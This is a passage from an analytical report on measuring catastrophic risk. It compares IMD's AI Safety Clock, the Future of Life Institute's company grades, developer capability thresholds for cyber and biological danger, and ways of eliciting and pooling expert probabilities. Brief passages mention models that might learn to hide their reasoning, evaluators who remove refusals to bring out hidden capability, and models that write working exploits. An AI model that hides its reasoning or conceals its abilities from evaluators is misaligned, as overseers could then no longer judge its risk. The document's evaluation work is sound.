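The team has also counted one milestone twice. In September 2025 it wrote that agents had moved from experimentation to mainstream deployment, and in March 2026 it called the same change the defining shift of the previous six months. Scoring each ability separately would make such double counting easier to spot.

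Some of the evidence for the March move has little to do with uncontrolled AI. IMD mentioned that the payments company Block had cut 40% of its staff, or 4,000 people, because of AI, and that AI threatened women's jobs more than men's. These job losses are serious, but they don't obviously bring the world nearer to losing control of AI. Other evidence is more relevant. IMD cited signs that Anthropic's models could detect thoughts that researchers had planted in them, which it thought hinted that models might learn to hide their reasoning. It also cited a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. IMD did not say how much each item contributed to the two-minute move.

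Michael Wade, the IMD professor who directs the centre, says effective regulation could slow the clock or even reverse it. So far every move has been towards midnight. In the period before March 2026, the European Union began enforcing its AI Act, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's global revenue, while the US government tried to stop individual states from regulating AI. The Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, and military use was one of IMD's main worries. The bad news seems to have outweighed the good, but without weights for these developments, readers can't tell how much European enforcement held the clock back, if at all.

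In March, IMD wrote that another powerful model would probably matter less to the clock's next move than whether AI crossed "certain thresholds". It suggested watching for agents that operate continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight, models that plan over long periods or coordinate with one another, and a growing role for AI in military decisions and critical infrastructure. These signals would be a decent basis for revising the clock in response to events if IMD defined them. At present, it could argue either way about whether almost any large deployment of agents has "minimal" oversight.

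It is unusual for a business school such as IMD to run a clock of this kind. The professors who explain the readings mostly work on strategy, marketing and digital business, so they probably know more about how companies adopt AI than about how a model might escape control. IMD says that few if any true experts on this risk exist, and it plans to consult more specialists. It also advertises its executive AI courses below the clock, so public interest in the clock may help it commercially. The centre bore the name of the technology company TONOMUS when the clock began, though the September 2025 update carried a note that the views were the authors' own. None of this shows that money has influenced a reading. The simpler problem is that IMD has published too little for anyone to tell whether another team with the same dashboard would arrive at 18 minutes.

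### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes with far more of its working. It measures how responsibly leading AI companies develop and release their systems. The institute published the first edition in November 2024 and now produces two a year. The summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. (An indicator here means one item on the scoresheet, such as whether a company has a whistleblowing policy.)

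| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at | Best grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, including outside tests | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published rules for finding and handling severe risks | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling much stronger AI | D+ |
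| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection of whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, incident reports, lobbying on safety laws | B+ |

The institute's staff first gather evidence on every company. For the summer edition, they used company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Staff then passed the evidence to seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise.

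Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a domain. The institute converts their letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them to get a domain score. It then averages the domain scores to get the company's overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, which the published table lists as a C, although one passage calls it a C+. Google DeepMind scored 2.01, also a C. The US company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed.

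The overall grade weights every domain equally, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information counts as much as its D+ for existential safety, which covers preparing to control much stronger AI. If existential safety made up half of the total and the other five domains shared the rest, Anthropic's published letter grades would average about 2.05, a C, instead of roughly 2.55. The existential safety grades are more relevant than the overall grade to a reader who cares mainly about catastrophe. No company scored above D+ in that domain, and one reviewer described Anthropic's plan as "sensible but entirely inadequate".

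Unlike IMD, the institute publishes the evidence behind its grades, so a company or critic can dispute a particular item. But it keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone chose C or that some chose B and others D.

### Why better grades don't mean less danger

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76 in July 2025. All three had improved a year later, as had Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI in the earlier edition). Of the seven companies in both editions, only xAI's score fell, from 1.23 to 0.65.

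Overall scores for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta rose noticeably over the same year, and Anthropic's rose slightly, but it would be hard to argue that AI became less dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's introduction to the 2026 edition describes Anthropic's Mythos system, which found thousands of previously unknown software security flaws and wrote working attacks for some of them for under $50 a run. The institute also found that all four companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to stop development if risks grew too high. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted this retreat.

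A company's grade and the risk it poses can rise together, because the index measures safeguards but not how dangerous the models would be without them. In an invented example, a model without safeguards would have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and safeguards prevent half of those cases, leaving a risk of 0.05%. If the next model is three times as dangerous without safeguards, but safeguards prevent two-thirds of cases, the company deserves a higher grade even though the remaining risk has doubled to 0.1%.

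Changes in grades also depend on which earlier edition is used for comparison. If the comparison starts from the December 2025 edition instead of the July 2025 one, the letter grades of OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai fell and only Meta's rose. The institute also added two indicators in 2026, for major incidents and military use, and one reviewer joined the panel. Small changes between editions may therefore come from changes to the indicators or the panel. The institute tells reviewers to judge companies against absolute standards rather than against one another, but it is unclear whether those standards should rise as models improve. Tests that were thorough enough for a chatbot in 2024 might be inadequate for a system that can break into computer networks.

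Because the grades depend on public information, a company that does good work in secret may score worse than one that publishes mediocre work. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it cannot verify companies' claims or assess how well they protect their models from theft. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reasonably advises readers to treat the grades as a benchmark of how companies govern themselves, not as a certificate that any product is safe.

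Two of the indicators also partly measure a company's attitude to the institute rather than its safety. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Answering the survey reveals useful information, and the endorsement is relevant to someone who thinks superintelligence is extremely dangerous, but a company could sincerely reject the ban and still test its models with great care. Since these are only two of 37 indicators, they probably have little effect on the overall grade.

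The index is updated less often than the models it concerns. Axios covered the summer edition on 7 July, about five weeks after the cutoff for evidence, and the Future of Life Institute still listed it as the latest edition on 2 December 2026. Until a new edition replaces it, OpenAI's grade is based on evidence from before the company announced the highest risk rating it has ever given a model.

### How a test result becomes a level

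That rating came from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said extra safeguards apply. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as a 29-page document that includes a rating system for the risks of AI models. The highest level for cybersecurity is Critical. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that earlier OpenAI models had reached only High, the level below.

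A capability threshold starts as a written description. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as Critical if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without step-by-step human direction. No single test measures all of this, so testers choose tasks that resemble parts of it, such as writing an attack for a known flaw, and count how many the model completes.

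Testers also have to bring out everything the model can do. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. The leading companies therefore test versions from which they have removed the tendency to refuse, and give them software tools that help with long tasks. Poor preparation makes a model look safer than it is. A successful attack in a test proves that the model is capable of it, but a failed one may show only that the testers gave the wrong instructions.

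The last step is judgement. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, a news report on the September announcement, lists public and private benchmarks and expert assessments as the evidence. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for developing attacks, which mainly shows that the benchmark had become too easy to reveal the model's limits. Someone still had to decide whether the model could also defeat many well-protected systems in the real world.

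OpenAI concluded in stages that Astra met its Critical threshold. On 6 August, the company decided that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the model, and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, the company said that Astra did meet it, the first model it had placed at that level.

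A company that "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a capability threshold has not found that the model "meets" it. The model may have done alarmingly well, or the company's tests may have been too weak to show that it was safe. Acting at that point is sensible, since waiting for proof that a model can attack well-defended networks might mean waiting for an attack. But the distinction matters for tracking the growth of AI's abilities, because a developer that raises a model's level when in doubt and one that waits for firm evidence may assign different levels to models with the same ability.

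This process is much faster than a clock or an index. The public learned of the August finding within a day, and the firm designation followed 25 days after the first warning. The delay before testing is harder to see. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI completed outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, so staff may work with a dangerous model for some time before outsiders have finished assessing it. Even so, each important model brings a new reading. By 19 November, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, was already writing about GPT-6.2 Astra and the system card that came with it. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results.)

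Anthropic rates chemical and biological weapons separately from other dangers. According to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, the model reached the company's CB-1 threshold but not the higher CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Evidence for such a finding is harder to collect than in cybersecurity, where a tester can run an attack on a computer and see whether it works, because nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon. A human uplift trial comes closer to a direct test by comparing how well people with and without access to a model do on a harmless substitute task. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that, as of June 2026, no company had run such trials on the flagship models the reviewers graded.

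### The developer as its own examiner

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose the tests and decided whether Astra had passed. Anthropic did the same for Opus 5.5. Developers have good reasons to be involved, since they can test a model months before anyone else and can study versions the public will never see. They also have a stake in the result, because a higher level can delay a release or limit what customers may do.

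The Astra case suggests that developers do sometimes give their own models inconvenient risk ratings. OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards and restrict access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. A sceptic could reply that calling a model too dangerous to release fully also advertises how capable it is. A rating can be both inconvenient and good publicity, and outsiders need independent tests to tell whether it is honest or has been set too high or too low to suit the developer.

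The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay some of their outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group considers the evidence, but the company's leaders can overrule the group. The reviewers could not identify anyone at Google DeepMind with clear authority to stop a release independently of the executives.

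Outside pressure has begun to limit developers' control over safety decisions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. A developer's decision that a model is safe enough to release is therefore no longer final. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reported in early December that OpenAI would allow some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Their value will depend on whether they can see failed tests, publish unwelcome results and dispute a level before release.

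The thresholds also don't cover every developer. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have published no safety framework of their own. If one of them built a model as capable as Astra, the company would have no threshold to declare crossed, and a count of official designations would stay the same.

### Changing the scale

A developer can change what a level means by moving the threshold at which it begins, or by keeping the threshold and changing what the company must do on reaching it. Anthropic did the latter in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Earlier versions committed the company to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it only has to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. IMD cited the change among its reasons for moving the clock in March, saying that a more flexible roadmap with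 non-binding commitments had replaced the policy. That is slightly inaccurate, since the policy still exists under the same name, but the promise to pause did become much weaker.

There is a serious argument for the change. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world could end up with equally powerful models and worse safeguards. But every developer can use this argument, and once each company's restraint depends on the others, all of them can continue while blaming one another. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's framework also leaves room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from their own commitments to pause. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article, claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies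 set thresholds and then shifted them under competitive pressure.

One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet the panel gave Anthropic's framework a B−, the highest grade in that domain. The framework had the most detailed definitions and threat models, a named officer responsible for the policy, outside checks on whether the company followed its procedures, and external reviews of its risk reports. Version 3.0 may therefore describe the dangers quite well while requiring the company to do less about them.

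This complicates comparisons over time. If Anthropic announces in 2027 that a model has reached a higher threshold, readers will still learn something about the model's abilities, but less than before about whether Anthropic will pause. The institute recommends that Anthropic restore its commitment to pause and replace verbal descriptions with numerical thresholds. Numbers would make unannounced changes easier to notice, though a poorly chosen number can be worse than a good description. For example, a threshold of 90% on ExploitBench would be precise but would reveal very little about whether a model could attack a power company.

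A level can also fall without any change in the rules. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to well-protected systems, so the same model might drop below the threshold if defenders fixed enough flaws in those systems. A developer might also train a later model to have fewer dangerous skills. The table compares what would have to change before each instrument indicated less danger.

| | What it measures | Who decides | What triggers revision | What would make it show less danger |
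|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMD's AI Safety Clock | How near uncontrolled AI is to being able to do significant harm | A team at IMD | Developments that IMD considers important; no fixed dates | Effective regulation, according to IMD |
| AI Safety Index | Companies' safeguards and openness | Seven outside reviewers, whom the Future of Life Institute selects | A new edition, about every six months | Better safeguards or fuller disclosure, even if models grow more dangerous |
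| OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability levels | The dangerous abilities of a particular model | The developer | A new model or new test results | A less capable model, stronger defences where the definition depends on them, or a looser definition |

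## How expert probabilities are elicited and combined

Clock settings, company grades and capability levels rest on judgement, but their publishers don't state that judgement as a probability. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from specialists. An organiser picks a panel, defines the event and the forecast period, and collects individual answers with reasons. In some studies, the panel members then read one another's reasons and answer again. Finally, the organiser combines the answers into one number. Choices made during this process can change that number by a factor of ten.

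### Recruiting a panel and collecting answers

Williams and colleagues looked for nuclear specialists through professional organisations, staff pages and the author lists of reports. To avoid a panel of like-minded people, they also asked each person to nominate two people who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. They emailed 514 specialists directly, and 239 people registered an interest. Of these, 171 had enough experience (five years in the field, or two years and a relevant graduate degree) and 110 finished the first survey, so the views of the others are unknown. A quarter of the 110 were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan, but very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the wars in the survey would start.

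Next, the organiser words the question and must settle borderline cases before anyone answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions every few months. In spring 2026 it asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median specialist and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

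Panel members then answer alone. The median specialist in the 2024 nuclear study spent about seven and a half hours on its two surveys and wrote roughly 3,800 words of explanation. Williams and colleagues paid people for their time and checked each person's answers for consistency. Suppose someone puts the chance of nuclear catastrophe at 5% overall, the chance of a particular war at 20%, and the chance of catastrophe if that war happens at 10%. The war then accounts for 2 of the 5 percentage points. The other 3 must come from the 80% of cases without the war, so the chance of catastrophe in those cases must be 3 ÷ 0.8, or 3.75%. A figure above 5% would contradict their other answers. The researchers dropped fewer than 5% of the forecasts as contradictory, but 50 of the 151 participants had at least one dropped, so even people skilled at this kind of reasoning find it hard.

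Some organisers also have experts exchange reasons, usually through the Delphi method: experts rate each risk anonymously, see how the others reasoned, and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2025 study of AI risks that used this method over three rounds. Anonymity means that a junior researcher needn't defer to a famous one, but people may still drift towards the middle because it looks safe. When the answers converge, an organiser can't easily tell whether the panel has learned something or is just avoiding disagreement. The 2024 nuclear study had no second round of this sort, since its second survey asked about policies, so its spread of answers shows what specialists thought before any such exchange.

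### Three averages of the same five answers

Suppose five specialists put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean of their answers is 15.2%, and the median, or middle answer, is 5%.

Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. Multiplying them together and taking the fifth root gives 0.0421, which converts back to a probability of about 4.0% (0.0421 ÷ 1.0421).

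So the same five people's estimates give a headline probability of 15% when combined by the mean, or 4% by the geometric mean of odds. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the expected death toll is about 1.5 million with the first method and 400,000 with the second.

The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks that one of the five specialists understands the danger correctly but doesn't know which, because giving each a one-in-five chance of being right yields exactly 15.2%. However, high answers dominate the mean. The specialist who said 50% contributes 10 of the 15.2 points, while the one who said 0.1% could have said one in a million and hardly changed the result. Forecasts of nuclear war do vary this much. In March 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London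 in the following month. Their answers ran from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion. Because of the highest answer, their mean would be at least 1 in 40,000 even if the other seven had said zero.

The geometric mean of odds gives small answers more influence than the arithmetic mean does. It treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about equal to the step from 1% to 10%, which is sensible if the forecasters have thought hard about small probabilities and each knows something the others don't. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, pools answers on a geometric scale. Three of its members put the chance of an accidental biological or chemical disaster at 10%, 2% and 0.8%, and the combined figure was 2.6%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 4.3%. But one careless answer can ruin the geometric average. If the lowest of the five specialists says one in a million instead of 0.1%, the result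 falls from 4% to about 1%, and a single answer of zero makes the panel's probability zero.

The median stays at 5% in both of those cases. Williams and colleagues chose it because it is simple, transparent and resistant to extreme answers, and because in their earlier work it was never the highest or lowest of the methods they compared. Its drawback is that it doesn't reflect how far above it the higher estimates are. If the specialists who said 20% and 50% both became 90% sure of disaster, the median would still be 5%.

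The choice also affects how much an indicator changes in response to news. Suppose all five specialists learn something that triples their odds. The geometric mean of odds rises from 4.0% to 11.2% and the median from 5% to 13.6%, so the combined odds triple in both cases. The mean rises from 15.2% to 27%, but would have to reach 35% for its odds to triple. An indicator that used the mean would therefore understate a change that the whole panel agreed on.

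None of the three is correct for every purpose. I would trust a published average more if it came with the individual answers. For a minister dividing a budget, the mean is more suitable than its reputation among forecasters suggests.

### Asking nuclear specialists

Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked specialists on proliferation and national security to estimate the chance of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks anywhere in the world over the next five and ten years (*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, 2005). The median answer for a nuclear attack was 10% over five years and 20% over ten. The means, which CBS News reported, were 16.4% and 29.2%, higher than the medians because some specialists gave very high answers. The ten-year mean was more widely repeated than the median, as in the Acronym Institute's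 *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005).

Almost four-fifths of Lugar's specialists thought their country spent too little on preventing proliferation, and more than half wanted an increase of at least 50%. That doesn't make their estimates wrong, since people who know how badly a country guards its warheads have good reason to want more spent on security. But people also choose this career because the danger worries them, so a survey of the field will tend to miss those who looked at the problem and decided to work on something else.

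Both of the Lugar survey's forecast periods have ended without a nuclear attack, which makes it one of the few surveys of its kind that anyone can check against events. The result is only weak evidence for the lower forecasts, because a sceptic who put the risk of an attack at 2% gave this outcome a 98% chance, and a specialist who put the risk at 20% still gave it 80%. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras reviews the survey alongside other estimates. He doubts that anyone will determine the risk precisely, and asks instead whether the attempt can produce insights useful for policy.

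By that standard, the 2024 study did better than Lugar's, because Williams and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance of various events by 2030 and then say how each event would change their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, median specialist | Effect on the specialist's forecast | Chance, median superforecaster | Effect on the superforecaster's forecast |
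|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, not a test | 1% | × 4 | 0.5% | × 6.7 |
| Accidental nuclear detonation | 1% | no change | 0.05% | no change |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | × 2.3 | 19% | × 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | × 1.5 | 30% | × 1.2 |
| Over 500 deaths in fighting between India and Pakistan in one year | 20% | × 1.4 | 6.5% | no change |

These multipliers are the closest thing the 5% estimate has to a revision rule, and they give more guidance on revision than either of the clocks does. If China invaded Taiwan, a reader could raise the estimate to about 11.5% without waiting for a new survey. That revision would be crude, since the middle half of the specialists gave multipliers from 1 to 5.5 for that event. People might also react differently to a real invasion than to an imagined one.

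A median can hide disagreement among forecasters. For an accidental detonation, the table lists "no change" for both groups, yet about half of the specialists and 60% of the superforecasters would raise their forecast after such an accident. Roughly 15% would lower it, because they think the shock would force governments to act.

Specialists may also overrate the danger they study. Those who chose to answer questions about the Korean Peninsula put the chance that Korea would be the main cause of any catastrophe at 28%, compared with 20% among the other specialists. The researchers found no statistically significant difference for the other regions they tested, so the effect looks mild.

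### How wording and selection change the answers on AI

The longest series of AI risk estimates comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations for the latest survey to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

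In its last two surveys, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose by only about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean is probably the better guide to how much opinion changed. People prefer round numbers and few answer 7%, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a small share of respondents give higher answers. Across all versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so only a thin majority kept the median at that level.

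The question has no end date, so nobody can convert the answers into a yearly rate. It also combines extinction with a permanent loss of power, so a respondent who thinks machines may come to run the world without killing anyone can give a high probability.

Estimates vary with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, also reports answers to a version that asked only about catastrophe from human inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, double that of the general question, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the same outcome. It would be contradictory for one person to give both answers, but different people answered the two versions. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the event easier to imagine. According to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think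 There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, between 38% and 51.4% of respondents gave the outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

Questions about dates are even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 round, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same event, the date was 2098, 56 years later.

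The answer format can affect estimates of small probabilities. In research by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median estimate of an existential catastrophe was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two formats also came with different examples, so either the units or the examples could have caused the difference.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents the objection that the AI Impacts questions are slanted towards existential danger. Researchers who find the questions absurd can also ignore the invitation, and nine in ten of those invited in 2024 did not respond, though their reasons are unknown. The direction of this bias is unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who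 are optimistic about what AI can achieve. AI Impacts thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the traits that the organisers could observe, but it doesn't show whether worried researchers were more likely to respond.

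Estimates of AI risk can be much higher when the people asked are already worried about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question before it began. Their median was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the 5% from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, which may explain much of the gap, but the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and asked the question more than two years after the original survey. Interviews with insiders have the same weakness. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading AI companies, one of whom compared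 the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Palisade acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

A low threshold for catastrophe can also make a probability sound more alarming than it is. In the 2025 Delphi study, experts thought that, without new action, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years (University of Queensland, 2026). "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. These outcomes are far from equally severe. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI alone came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about a fifth of the financial threshold.

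The 18 figures also don't combine easily. If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be at most 0.9^18, or 15%, so the chance of a catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%. They surely aren't independent, because one failure could count under several headings, so the total could be anywhere from about 10% to near certainty. Asking the same experts for one overall probability would have shown whether they had noticed how high a total their separate figures could imply.

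In spring 2026, LEAP's organisers used a much higher threshold, which was AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article gives the specialists' median answers as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The table lists these with the other AI results, including those of the 2022 tournament.

| Study | Who answered | Endpoint | Median probability |
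|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists; superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 12%; 2.1% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers | The same | 10% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | Experts on AI risk | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or collapse of democracy, within five years | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
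| LEAP, 2026 | AI specialists; superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 5%; 2.4% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI specialists; superforecasters | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event, by 2050 | 62%; 70% |

The 12% figure from 2022 and the 5% figure from 2026 came from different panels, and the tournament's panel was small, so the fall does not show that AI specialists have become less worried.

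A panel's median forecast does not show how uncertain the panel is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) split the variation in the panel's forecasts into disagreement between specialists and the uncertainty each specialist expressed, and found that each accounted for roughly half. The median specialist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the panel gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

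### Why discussion did not close the gap

Specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for both dangers in the 2022 tournament. The specialists' median for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8%, and the superforecasters' was 4%. For an AI catastrophe, the specialists' figure was almost six times the superforecasters'. Specialists put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 3%, while superforecasters put it below 1%, according to Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?*.

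The Forecasting Research Institute designed the tournament to make participants argue. They forecast first alone, then in teams, and later in teams that mixed specialists with superforecasters. They could win money for persuading others. After months, the specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts were still far apart.

People may disagree about AI risk because they haven't engaged with each other's best arguments. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all AI specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind, and limited the search to those that would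 resolve by 2030. The researchers estimated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

This is partly because a sceptic has to multiply their odds by about 200 to move from 0.12% to 20%. A frightening laboratory result might be two or three times as likely in a world where AI will escape control as in one where it won't. Seven or eight independent results of that strength would be enough if they all pointed the same way. But a sceptic who expects some alarming results even in a safe world will give each one less weight.

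Much of the disagreement was also about timing. When the Institute asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Most sceptics in this project therefore didn't think powerful AI was harmless. They differed from the concerned group on questions that no experiment finishing by 2030 can settle. These sceptics thought the world changes slowly and people would have time to respond, while the concerned group expected very capable systems within decades and doubted that anyone would control them.

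I find the superforecasters' case hard to assess, because their record comes mainly from questions where the near future resembled the recent past. Assuming that it will is a good habit when forecasting elections and oil prices, but it may be a bad one for a technology with no close precedent. The specialists know the technology, but few of them have had to track the accuracy of their predictions, and many entered the field because they were already worried.

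Superforecasters, however, thought a smaller AI disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, more likely than the specialists did. The public's estimate was lower than both groups' at 35%, although its estimate for nuclear catastrophe had been higher than both. The public sample was recruited through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in world news, so it wasn't typical either. The two expert groups agree that AI will probably do serious damage, but they disagree about whether the damage could reach a tenth of humanity, a question on which evidence is lacking.

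### Partial checks on the forecasters

Williams and colleagues asked participants to guess the median specialist's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. To predict the others' answers, someone who believes they are honest and well informed has to work out what the evidence supports. Earlier research by members of the team found that forecasts obtained this way can be as accurate as those rewarded for matching the truth.

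That evidence can only come from questions with known answers. When the answer is unknown, a participant who thinks the panel is badly mistaken does best by predicting the panel's mistaken answer.

Predictions about other people's answers can also be mistaken for probabilities. LEAP's organisers asked specialists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. They first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. Readers objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* that nobody had asked for a probability, and the Institute corrected its report. The two can differ a great deal, because a specialist who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect a fifth of the panel to see it as rapid.

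Short-run questions about AI are a harder test for forecasters, who have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters were off by about twice as much, even though they have the better general record.

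AI Impacts' surveys show a similar pattern, although the event being forecast hasn't happened yet. The date by which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. In eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. If the early estimates had been sound, revisions should have made the date later about as often as earlier, but all three made it earlier.

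LEAP's 2026 questions allow a rough check of whether the same people underestimate the risk, because specialists also estimated it under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and the median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2%. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, and the median was 10%. With no scenario specified, it was 5%. These answers imply that if the panel became certain of rapid progress, its estimate for 2100 should double, and its estimate for 2030 should roughly triple, from 0.3% to 1%.

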